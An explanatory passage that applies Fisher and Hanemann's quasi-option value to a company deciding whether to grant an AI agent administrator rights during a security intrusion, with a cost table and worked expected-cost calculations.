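In Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical example, preserving a mountain habitat in Mexico might allow researchers to breed a perennial corn from a wild relative. The expected future benefits are \$3.1 billion from developing the land and \$0.8 billion from preserving it. Preserving it still has an option value of \$0.33 billion, so development should begin only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

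Waiting keeps every option open in the land example, but during an intrusion it can cause permanent damage. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes the same complication in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but the damage to the climate if governments wait is also hard to reverse.

Suppose the company has to decide at noon whether to give its agent administrator rights. It can also wait until 1 p.m., by which time staff will know whether the attack is serious. They put the chance of that at 40%. The company estimates the lasting costs as follows:

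- Granting the rights costs \$3 million at either time, including the clean-up and the risk from whatever remains.
- If the attack is serious, waiting until 1 p.m. allows \$2 million of permanent damage.
- If the attack is serious and the company still refuses at 1 p.m., it loses another \$10 million.
- If the attack is minor, staff can deal with it at no extra cost.

| Choice | Cost if serious | Cost if minor | Expected cost |
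|---|---|---|---|
| Grant at noon | \$3 million | \$3 million | \$3.0 million |
| Wait, then grant only if serious | \$5 million | \$0 | \$2.0 million |
| Never grant | \$12 million | \$0 | \$4.8 million |

If a company considered only granting at noon or never granting, it would grant at noon, but waiting until 1 p.m. is cheaper. Applying the formula means treating costs as negative benefits. From 1 p.m. on, a company that knows how serious the attack is has an expected cost of $0.4\times3=1.2$ million. Without that knowledge, its better choice is to grant access at a cost of \$3 million, since refusing would have an expected cost of $0.4\times10=4$ million. The option value is therefore \$1.8 million. Granting at noon prevents expected damage of only $0.4\times2=0.8$ million in the first hour, so the company should wait. It should grant at noon if a serious attack would do more than \$4.5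 million of damage in that hour.

The calculation changes if the attacker might do something by 1 p.m. that makes the grant useless, such as destroying the backups that the agent would need. Let $q$ be the chance of this in a serious attack. The expected cost of waiting is then

$$0.4\,\big(2+10q+3(1-q)\big)=2+2.8q$$

in millions of dollars. Waiting costs more than granting at noon if $q$ is above about 36%.

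Waiting is also useful only if staff learn something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann assume that people learn the same amount whether or not they commit, which may be false here. If only an agent with administrator rights could find out how far the attacker had got, staff would know no more at 1 p.m. than at noon. They would have to grant the rights without that knowledge, at an expected cost of \$3.8 million, so granting them at noon would be better. A company might avoid this choice by first giving the agent narrow access that leaves little behind but is enough to find out whether the attack is serious.

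A company that reduces the lasting cost of granting access should often grant it sooner. If a broker, a separate emergency instance and a tested plan for replacing secrets cut that cost from \$3 million to \$1 million, granting access at noon costs \$1 million, while waiting has an expected cost of $0.4\times(2+1)=1.2$ million. The company should therefore grant access at noon.
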